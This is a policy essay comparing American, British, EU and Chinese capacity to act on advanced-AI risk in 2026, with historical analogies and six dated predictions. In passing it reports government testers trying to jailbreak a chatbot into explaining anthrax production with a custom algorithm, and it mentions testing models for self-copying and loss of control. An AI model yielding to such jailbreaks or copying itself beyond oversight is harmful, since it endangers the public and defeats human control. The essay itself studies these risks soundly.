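### How much did lack of capacity matter?

The government responded clumsily because it lacked authority. The department feared that hostile foreigners would misuse Fable, but the law it used led Anthropic to cut off every American customer as well. The department could have done less damage if it had had a statutory power to delay a release or demand a specific repair. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process.

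The administration deliberately gave up some of its authority. It revoked the rule that made companies share test results, disclaimed any licensing power in the June order, and asked for no new rules in October. When officials were worried enough in June, they found a legal power and used it without waiting for other departments. American agencies had likewise mobilised at the end of 1999 with the staff and laws they already had.

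Money was short too, but officials had little reason to blame that for what happened to CAISI, since keeping a director and publishing finished reports cost almost nothing. Security concerns may explain some of the silence, since details of a model's hacking skills could help attackers, and some officials wanted national security agencies to take over the work. That would justify withholding technical details, but hardly every result.

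The administration did ask Congress to raise enforcement funding for Kessler's bureau from $122 million to $301 million, an increase about twelve times CAISI's budget. The request shows that officials could ask for more money, but not how much they valued model testing, because most of the bureau's work has nothing to do with AI models. The White House proposed cutting a further $700 million from CISA, which the June order made partly responsible for the new tests.

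The main proposals to enlarge CAISI came from members of Congress, with support from OpenAI. One House bill would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the appropriations committee's ceiling allowed. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million, but it stalled after most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

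## How able are other governments to act on AI risk?

Britain has a stronger team for testing advanced AI models than the United States, but the team cannot order a company to change anything. The European Union has wider legal powers than the United States over the companies that make these models, but few experts to use them. Chinese companies need a security assessment before they release a chatbot to the public, but regulators there look mainly for dangers other than catastrophe.

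### Britain's testers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that in 2026 AISI had almost six times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, and more than three times the staff. CAISI's budget was about $15 million, which implies a little under $90 million for AISI.

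AISI's staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, and part of their job is to misuse models before anyone else does. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused.

The companies' safety documents are good evidence of AISI's skill. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the difference is striking because the two agencies have agreed to share research and testing.

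Money affects what testers can find. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each independent try. Testers who can afford 10 tries have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while those who can afford 200 have a 98% chance. An underfunded agency could therefore report in good faith that a dangerous model is safe.

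AISI has no regulatory powers. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, and a company that disagrees with its findings can release the model anyway. AISI does have influence within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, calls for regulation were still growing, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path". One difficulty is that the institute relies on the goodwill of companies that might share less with a regulator. Britain is also a fairly small market, so an American company could withhold a model from it at modest cost.

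These are real reasons for caution, but they don't fully explain the delay. The same companies already have to comply with European law, so similar British rules would add little to their costs. The government has had a large majority in Parliament since 2024, so it could have given AISI a legal right to test models, but it has chosen not to so far.

Ministers did respond to the events of 2026. On 12 October the UK government announced measures under the title *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*. They include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to AI incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). Twelve days later, the Treasury announced a larger AI package. The summary of *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) mentions spreading the benefits of AI and helping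 British AI firms grow before it mentions keeping the country safe.

### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. Their developers have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office now has three main powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out in order of severity:

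1. It can demand documents, including technical documentation and summaries of the training data.
2. If the documents are not enough, or a panel of scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and ask for the source code.
3. It can require a developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

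The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that could exceed €9 billion.

Most large developers, though not Meta, have signed a code of practice that helps them show they comply. The code names four catastrophic risks: loss of human control, sophisticated cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

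The European Commission intends to use its powers sparingly, and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It calls confidential-style technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers only if those discussions are insufficient.

This approach could work, because a company has a reason to cooperate if it knows the Commission can recall its model. But it makes enforcement hard for outsiders to judge. Christoph suggests the office could start by formally asking every signatory to show how it is keeping its promises, which would establish a routine before anything goes wrong.

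Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests how long penalties for AI companies may take. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months but did not fine the company until December 2025. At that pace, the first fine over a general-purpose AI model would come around the end of 2028.

### A small office and a postponed law

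In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research, innovation and other parts of the law. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and says even fewer independent experts are qualified to evaluate those models. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's platform team, by contrast, could draw on years of experience with competition law and a larger staff.

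National governments have been slow too. Many missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate the authorities that would enforce their share of the AI Act. The delay matters more for uses such as software that screens job applicants than for the most advanced models, which the Commission supervises itself.

The EU classes such uses as "high-risk" and has postponed its main rules for them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It officially cited a lack of capacity, saying that the technical standards and the organisations that would check compliance were not ready. The EU has since adopted the delay, which does not affect the powers over general-purpose models, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

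The standards were late, but the delay also suited industry. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The EU postponed rules that would burden many European businesses and kept those that fall mostly on a few American companies. Incentives could explain that pattern, but so could the official explanation, because the code of practice for general-purpose models was already finished.

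### Five months to get Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the EU had no legal means of demanding access to it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained a later model, Mythos 5, in September after five months of negotiations (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic's selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

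The Commission's enforcement powers took effect about five weeks before ENISA got access, and may have strengthened its position. But American export controls in June had cut off foreign users, and the White House had earlier objected to Anthropic's plans to widen access, so the delay may not have been entirely Anthropic's choice. Britain has the same weakness, because Washington could stop AISI from testing an American model even if the company were willing.

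### China's emergency plans

Chinese leaders put AI on their list of possible disasters before Mythos existed. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan named AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

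*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reviews steps China took in late 2025. In September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for AI emergencies, with four levels of severity and advice on prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. It also updated its safety framework to include preventing loss of control over AI. In October, China revised its Cybersecurity Law to cover the monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

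Neither the framework nor the emergency guidelines are binding. The measures that Zhang and colleagues review are mostly rules, standards and company pledges rather than drills in which officials rehearse a response. Without drills, a government may not discover that its plan doesn't work, though Britain's pandemic exercises show that drills can achieve little if nobody acts on the lessons.

China's binding rules for AI companies are stricter than anything in Britain. Since August 2023, developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A detailed standard from 2025 lists 31 risks, which concern content, fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese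 regulation mainly addresses content and security rather than catastrophic risks. They want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, so they have a reason to stress this gap.

A lack of expertise is a weak explanation for it. A state-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese models that write computer code and judged two of them high-risk, partly because amateurs could use them to produce complete attack code. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but hasn't published the results. China's response to illegal CFC-11 shows that its government can enforce a rule quickly once it decides to. Officials may think that Chinese models are not yet dangerous enough to need such tests, or they may care more about political speech.

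### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first agreed to hold government talks on AI in November 2023 and met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In May 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to hold talks again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China formally established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to a nuclear hotline. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

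A hotline helps only if governments use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that in mid-November the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends making a habit of talking before a crisis. Even with that habit, a government that reports losing control of a model also reveals to its main rival what the model can do.

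Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a pledge on nuclear weapons that Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024. But such a pledge is hard to check from outside. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had also tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent argued that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

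Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi has said it must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi has little to lose from this position, because limits on the leading developers would fall mainly on American companies.

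### What do legislators believe?

Leaders' speeches are weak evidence about the many other politicians who would have to vote for a law. Some of the best-known evidence about them comes from ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligent AI. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, and it reported that most knew AI mainly from using chatbots occasionally. By December more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

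This suggests that many politicians had never heard the warning in detail, rather than that they had rejected it. But the evidence doesn't come from a survey. The politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than their colleagues, ControlAI wanted their signatures, and signing a statement commits a politician to very little. Fewer than a tenth of the members of the two Houses of Parliament signed. A neutral survey that asked a random sample of legislators how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and what they would give up to prevent one, would be much better evidence.

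### What is each government missing?

| | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for testing | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | A small unit (May 2026) in an office of more than 125 (2025) | Spread across several institutes |
| Budget for testing | Slightly under $90 million (2026) | Probably inadequate, according to Pour Demain (2026) | No single figure |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Legal right since August 2026; Mythos 5 by negotiation in September 2026 | Compulsory assessment of Chinese chatbots since August 2023 |
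| Power to compel changes | None at AISI; some legal changes announced in October 2026 | Fines, restrictions and recalls since August 2026 | Can refuse approval since August 2023 |
| What leaders say | Government warns of "growing AI risks" (October 2026) | Commission president quoted a warning of extinction (September 2023) | Xi called for early warning and emergency response (April 2025) |

Britain seems to have expertise but not authority, while the EU seems to have authority but not enough expertise. Both shortages exist partly because governments haven't made fixing them a priority. Even at €150,000 each, the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommends would cost €24 million a year, a tiny part of an EU budget of well over €150 billion. Hiring them would still be hard, because few people have the right skills and AI companies pay far more than the Commission. But AISI has recruited such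 people on a government budget.

The EU has also expressed more concern about AI risk than its spending reflects. In 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, quoting a statement by AI experts. In February 2025 she announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI.

China comes closest to having both expertise and authority but not making catastrophic risks a priority. It already makes companies submit their chatbots for assessment, so it could add a test of whether they help with biological weapons without a new agency or a long legislative fight. The lack of such a test is therefore stronger evidence of low priority than the lack of a British law, which would need parliamentary time and might reduce AISI's access.

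## What does the record predict as AI risk becomes more credible?

Governments took AI risk more seriously in 2026 than in 2025, but each of the leading ones still lacks something it would need to act on a warning. Some writers on AI expect governments to mobilise on a wartime scale once the danger is obvious, while others expect them to do little of use even after a disaster, and both groups cite COVID-19.

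### Will governments wake up all at once?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast that the US government would suddenly start taking AI seriously. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He also expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

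Aschenbrenner's main example is the spring of 2020. In late February few American officials took COVID-19 seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. He expects the government to be just as late and clumsy about AI, and then just as forceful. The example supports his expectation of a fast response, but it isn't evidence that the response would prevent harm, because most of that money went to households and firms after the damage had begun.

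His other example, the atomic bomb, took longer. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about a possible bomb. The government formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research. Full-scale work began only in December 1941, 28 months after the letter and the same month the United States entered the war.

A rival's success can increase government funding faster than a letter can. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and by 1959 the US National Science Foundation's budget had tripled, according to *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. Americans already knew about Soviet scientific progress before Sputnik, but it hadn't shaken their confidence.

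So far Aschenbrenner has been right about the mood in government. In June 2026 the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But by early December the companies had not merged, and the government was relying mainly on voluntary commitments. He could still be right about the rest, since his deadline is 2028. His examples are all cases in which the government eventually mobilised, but the asteroid search and the long neglect of computer security suggest that a government can also acknowledge a danger for decades without mobilising.

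Even if the project happens, it might not make AI safer. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence before China does, and safety is only one of his reasons for putting the government in charge. A government that takes a dangerous technology seriously can respond by building it faster, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

### Do forecasters expect too much sleepwalking?

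Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, thinks forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to prevent disasters. This is partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. The year 2000 bug is one of Schubert's examples.

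Nuclear weapons are another example. President John F. Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal.

Schubert's claim is about averages, so he can accept that Europe sleepwalked into the First World War. This makes the claim hard to test, since a few famous successes can't show what usually happens. A reader of his post suggested gathering a representative sample of past warnings to see how they turned out.

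A forecast can also change the risk it describes, as *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out. Suppose a government acts only on forecasts that put the chance of disaster at 50% or more, and that acting would cut the true risk from 60% to 10%. A forecast of 60% would then prompt action that lowers the risk to 10%, while a forecast of 10% would leave it at 60%. No single number is accurate, but a forecaster can accurately say that the risk is 60% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts.

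Schubert also lists five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The year 2000 bug met almost none of them, whereas AI may meet most.

| Sleepwalking is likelier if | Year 2000 bug | COVID-19, early 2020 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger arrives too fast | No, the date was known for decades | Partly, since there were weeks to react | Possibly |
| It is hard to see whether the danger is real | No | Yes, with so few tests | Yes, for loss of control |
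| It is less vivid than more immediate concerns | Until the mid-1990s | Until March | Less so since April 2026 |
| Rivals conflict, or each waits for others to pay | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes, especially the United States and China |
| The problem is harder than people thought | No | Containment was easier than Britain assumed | Nobody knows |

Schubert's argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume governments will do nothing, but a weaker reason to expect that they will do enough.

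### Gain-of-function research after COVID-19

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, is much more pessimistic. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) treats pandemic policy as a test case for AI policy. Governments fund much of the world's gain-of-function research, which alters germs in ways that can make them more contagious or more harmful, and few people profit from it. If governments did not stop after a pandemic that killed millions, he argues, they would be unlikely to restrain a hugely profitable industry after a smaller AI accident.

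In 2022 he could say that campaigners had achieved almost nothing. Washington has since done more, though slowly. The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline, and in September Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health was still funding risky work. The new policy came out in late July 2026, almost eleven months late and six and a half years after the pandemic began.

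The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a germ more transmissible or recreate an extinct one. An independent board will review projects that might fall into these categories. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal research money for up to five years. But the policy does not stop privately funded experiments. Stopping those would take a new law. The policy also generally allows researchers to design new germs on a computer, as long as they don't make them.

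Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter rules, thinks the new policy's wording is so uncertain that it could prove too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026). Officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

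The 2026 policy therefore counts against Soares's claim that a disaster changes little, but it supports a related worry that governments will change the wrong things. Cutting off grants takes very little capacity, whereas telling a dangerous experiment from a useful one and building defences against the next pandemic both take expertise. The same administration was cutting those defences.

COVID-19 was also an ambiguous warning about laboratories, since scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from one. A clear AI accident might have more effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Soares that governments can handle one problem well and an easier one badly, so a single failure proves little. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than stopping a few biologists, and governments have largely managed it.

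In another reply that supports Soares, a commenter recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg which found that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". CFCs met that condition once substitutes existed, but advanced AI plainly does not, because people want it.

Others thought a warning shot would matter mainly by frightening the companies. Two of Soares's readers, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, each estimated how likely a warning shot was to help by multiplying their guesses for separate steps. If one happens, Lifland's figures imply about a 0.9% chance that it makes the difference between disaster and a good outcome (50% × 35% × 5%). Larsen's imply a 56% chance that it leads to enough extra work to make AI safe (80% × 70%). Lifland assumed that disaster would otherwise follow, which explains some of the gap. But both men knew the subject well, so their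 sixtyfold disagreement shows how little anyone knew about the effect of a warning shot.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later published a book against building superintelligence. On its website, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* describes policymakers who assume the companies have AI under control and company staff who assume regulation will fix the problem. The White House accord of September 2026 partly fits this description because it relied on the companies to police themselves.

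### Do crises produce lasting rules?

A third view is that a crisis can produce durable rules if the right institutions already exist. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, consider binding global rules on AI close to impossible today but think a crisis could make them possible. They studied three earlier crises:

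- After the financial crash of 2007–08, governments gave more power to central banks and the G20, and turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board. Banks failed in all the big economies at once, so their governments wanted similar things.
- In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise to coordinate the response, and the government then centralised its planning for such attacks. Few international rules followed, because no global body had the job of making them.
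- During COVID-19 the World Health Organization already existed, but governments mostly went their own way.

The pandemic shows that having an institution is not enough if governments don't want to use it. Wilkinson and colleagues accept this and add three other factors: whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has accepted authority to respond, and whether incentives align.

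A published survey of historical warning shots reaches similar conclusions about international agreements. It covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19 because these cases are well documented, often come up in AI debates and led to different amounts of cooperation. It finds that agreements are more likely when a capable institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align and a remedy is ready.

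Chernobyl met most of these conditions. Its fallout crossed Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had lawyers and engineers whom both Cold War blocs trusted, so governments adopted two conventions within five months. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and produced no treaty. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the agency's members agreed only on a non-binding plan.

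Four cases cannot show which of five conditions matter, and once a treaty exists, it is easy to conclude that interests were aligned. The cases are also familiar from AI debates, so they may leave out many forgotten accidents that changed nothing. Even so, the finding about institutions holds up fairly well for treaties. It holds up less well within countries, where governments have often created new bodies after a shock. Taiwan opened its epidemic command centre the year after SARS, and Japan founded a new nuclear regulator. An AI crisis is therefore more likely to produce new national agencies than a strong treaty.

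Quick decisions made during a crisis can do avoidable damage, as the 1976 swine flu programme and the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models did. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many poorer countries had little say in the financial rules written after 2008, though the crash had hurt them too. They recommend drafting agreements and deciding what would trigger emergency powers before a crisis begins. Britain's draft influenza bill, later adapted for COVID-19, shows how useful such preparation can be.

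### Can governments build capacity fast enough?

AI is improving much faster than governments usually hire. In March 2024 the leading models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. By February 2026 they could do tasks that take about twelve hours, according to British government figures quoted in *dont say i didnt warn you*. Task length therefore grew 180-fold in 23 months, doubling about every three months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a slower doubling time of 4.7 months.

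The table applies that slower pace to the time governments have taken over comparable steps.

| Step | Time taken | Growth in AI ability over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Britain founded its AI institute after ChatGPT's release | 12 months | 6 times |
| The United States replaced its pathogen policy after Trump's order | 15 months | 9 times |
| Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after Fukushima | 18 months | 14 times |
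| The EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose AI after the AI Act took effect | 24 months | 34 times |
| The United States began full-scale work on the atomic bomb after Einstein's letter | 28 months | 62 times |

These multiples are only illustrations, because a model that can do tasks 14 times as long is not 14 times as dangerous, and the trend may slow down or speed up. Still, an agency designed for today's models could face very different ones by the time it starts work. Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to be automating much of software engineering by 2027 or 2028. If Congress founded a regulator in January 2027 and it took as long to set up as Japan's, it would start work in the middle of 2028. If Aschenbrenner is right, that would be after the change it was meant to prepare for.

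Speed also makes a danger harder to notice. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* distinguishes failures of detection from failures of action, and raises the concern that an AI system could cross a dangerous threshold before anyone with authority recognised it. A government in that position would appear to disbelieve the risk when it had no means of detecting it.

### Where the historical comparisons break down

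Armies and companies want AI much more than anyone wanted CFCs. In the 1970s biologists agreed to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had safety guidelines. Vermeer thinks this worked because the researchers were few, shared values and were discussing a narrow technical question. In 2023 campaigners called for a pause in AI development, but even many of the signatories ignored it.

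Governments can count uranium and inspect centrifuges, but anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style controls would suit AI only if AI depends on costly physical equipment that governments can monitor. The most advanced models currently need huge numbers of specialised chips. If cheaper models become dangerous too, the failed attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s may be a better guide.

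The companies also hold most of the expertise. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud computing firms would invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas Britain initially committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute. Nuclear regulators relied too much on the power companies, but a determined regulator could catch up because a reactor's design changed little from year to year. AI systems change faster, so an AI regulator would have to keep updating its expertise.

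Unlike CFCs, AI could itself help governments with inspections, because it can test software, read incident reports and search a company's records. The National Security Agency has already used Mythos to test software. If AI tools let 20 testers do the work of 200, a small agency might have enough capacity without a long hiring campaign. But the tools would not give the agency any legal powers, and it would probably be buying them from the companies it was supposed to check.

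### Six conditional predictions

The cases support fairly specific expectations about the next few years, mainly for the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The percentages are rough judgements, and officials who read the predictions could decide to prove them wrong.

1. **If a dangerous new ability or a serious accident becomes public, the government will announce a response within eight weeks (85%).** The Pentagon's research agency funded an emergency response team within weeks of the Morris worm, and President Gerald Ford announced the swine flu programme 11 days after his officials recommended it. In 2026 testing agreements followed Mythos within about a month. Reagan's directive on computer security took 15 months, but there the warning was secret. A public incident as alarming as Mythos that passed without any new order, agreement or office for eight weeks would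 refute the prediction.

2. **The first measures will be voluntary pledges or will use laws that already exist (80%).** The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and the Environmental Protection Agency used an existing law to ban most CFC aerosols in 1978. The main exception is swine flu, when Congress passed a liability law within months. The prediction fails if Congress makes safety tests compulsory within six months of the next major incident.

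3. **New binding rules will mostly cover harms that people have already seen (65%).** British planners prepared for influenza and for small outbreaks, and the American order of June 2026 dealt with hacking. The Montreal Protocol is a strong counterexample, and the EU's code for AI developers already covers biological weapons. The Trump administration is also reviving biosecurity work it had cut, out of fear that AI could help someone carry out an attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. If it makes AI companies test for biological risks before any such attack or near miss, the prediction is wrong.

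4. **Until at least the end of 2027, American officials will depend on the companies for most of what they know about unreleased models (80%).** The American and Japanese nuclear regulators both relied heavily on plant owners' records, and the 2026 accord lets AI companies choose their own auditors. A legal right to inspect unreleased models, which officials then used regularly, would show that this had changed. The EU already has broad powers to demand information, so it will be an early test of whether having such powers is enough.

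5. **American testing capacity will lag at least two years behind the change in belief (70%).** Mythos appeared in April 2026, when CAISI was much smaller than Britain's institute. If CAISI reaches the British institute's 2026 staff and budget before April 2028, the prediction is wrong. NASA's asteroid search and the shrinking of the cybersecurity agency CISA suggest that accepting a danger doesn't guarantee money or staff. Britain built its AI institute quickly, though, so the delay is not inevitable. AI tools might also make the number of staff a poor measure of capacity.

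6. **If a year passes without a serious new incident, governments will pay less attention and spend less on preparation (75%).** Interest in New Orleans's levees faded within a few years of Hurricane Katrina, and Britain closed its largest COVID-19 testing laboratory. It has happened with AI too. Lawfare found that G7 leaders had largely dropped their earlier warnings about global AI risks from their 2025 summit statement, which dwelt on adoption, energy and new markets. An increase in CAISI's budget after a quiet year would count against this prediction. But at the rate of incidents in 2026, a quiet year may not come soon.
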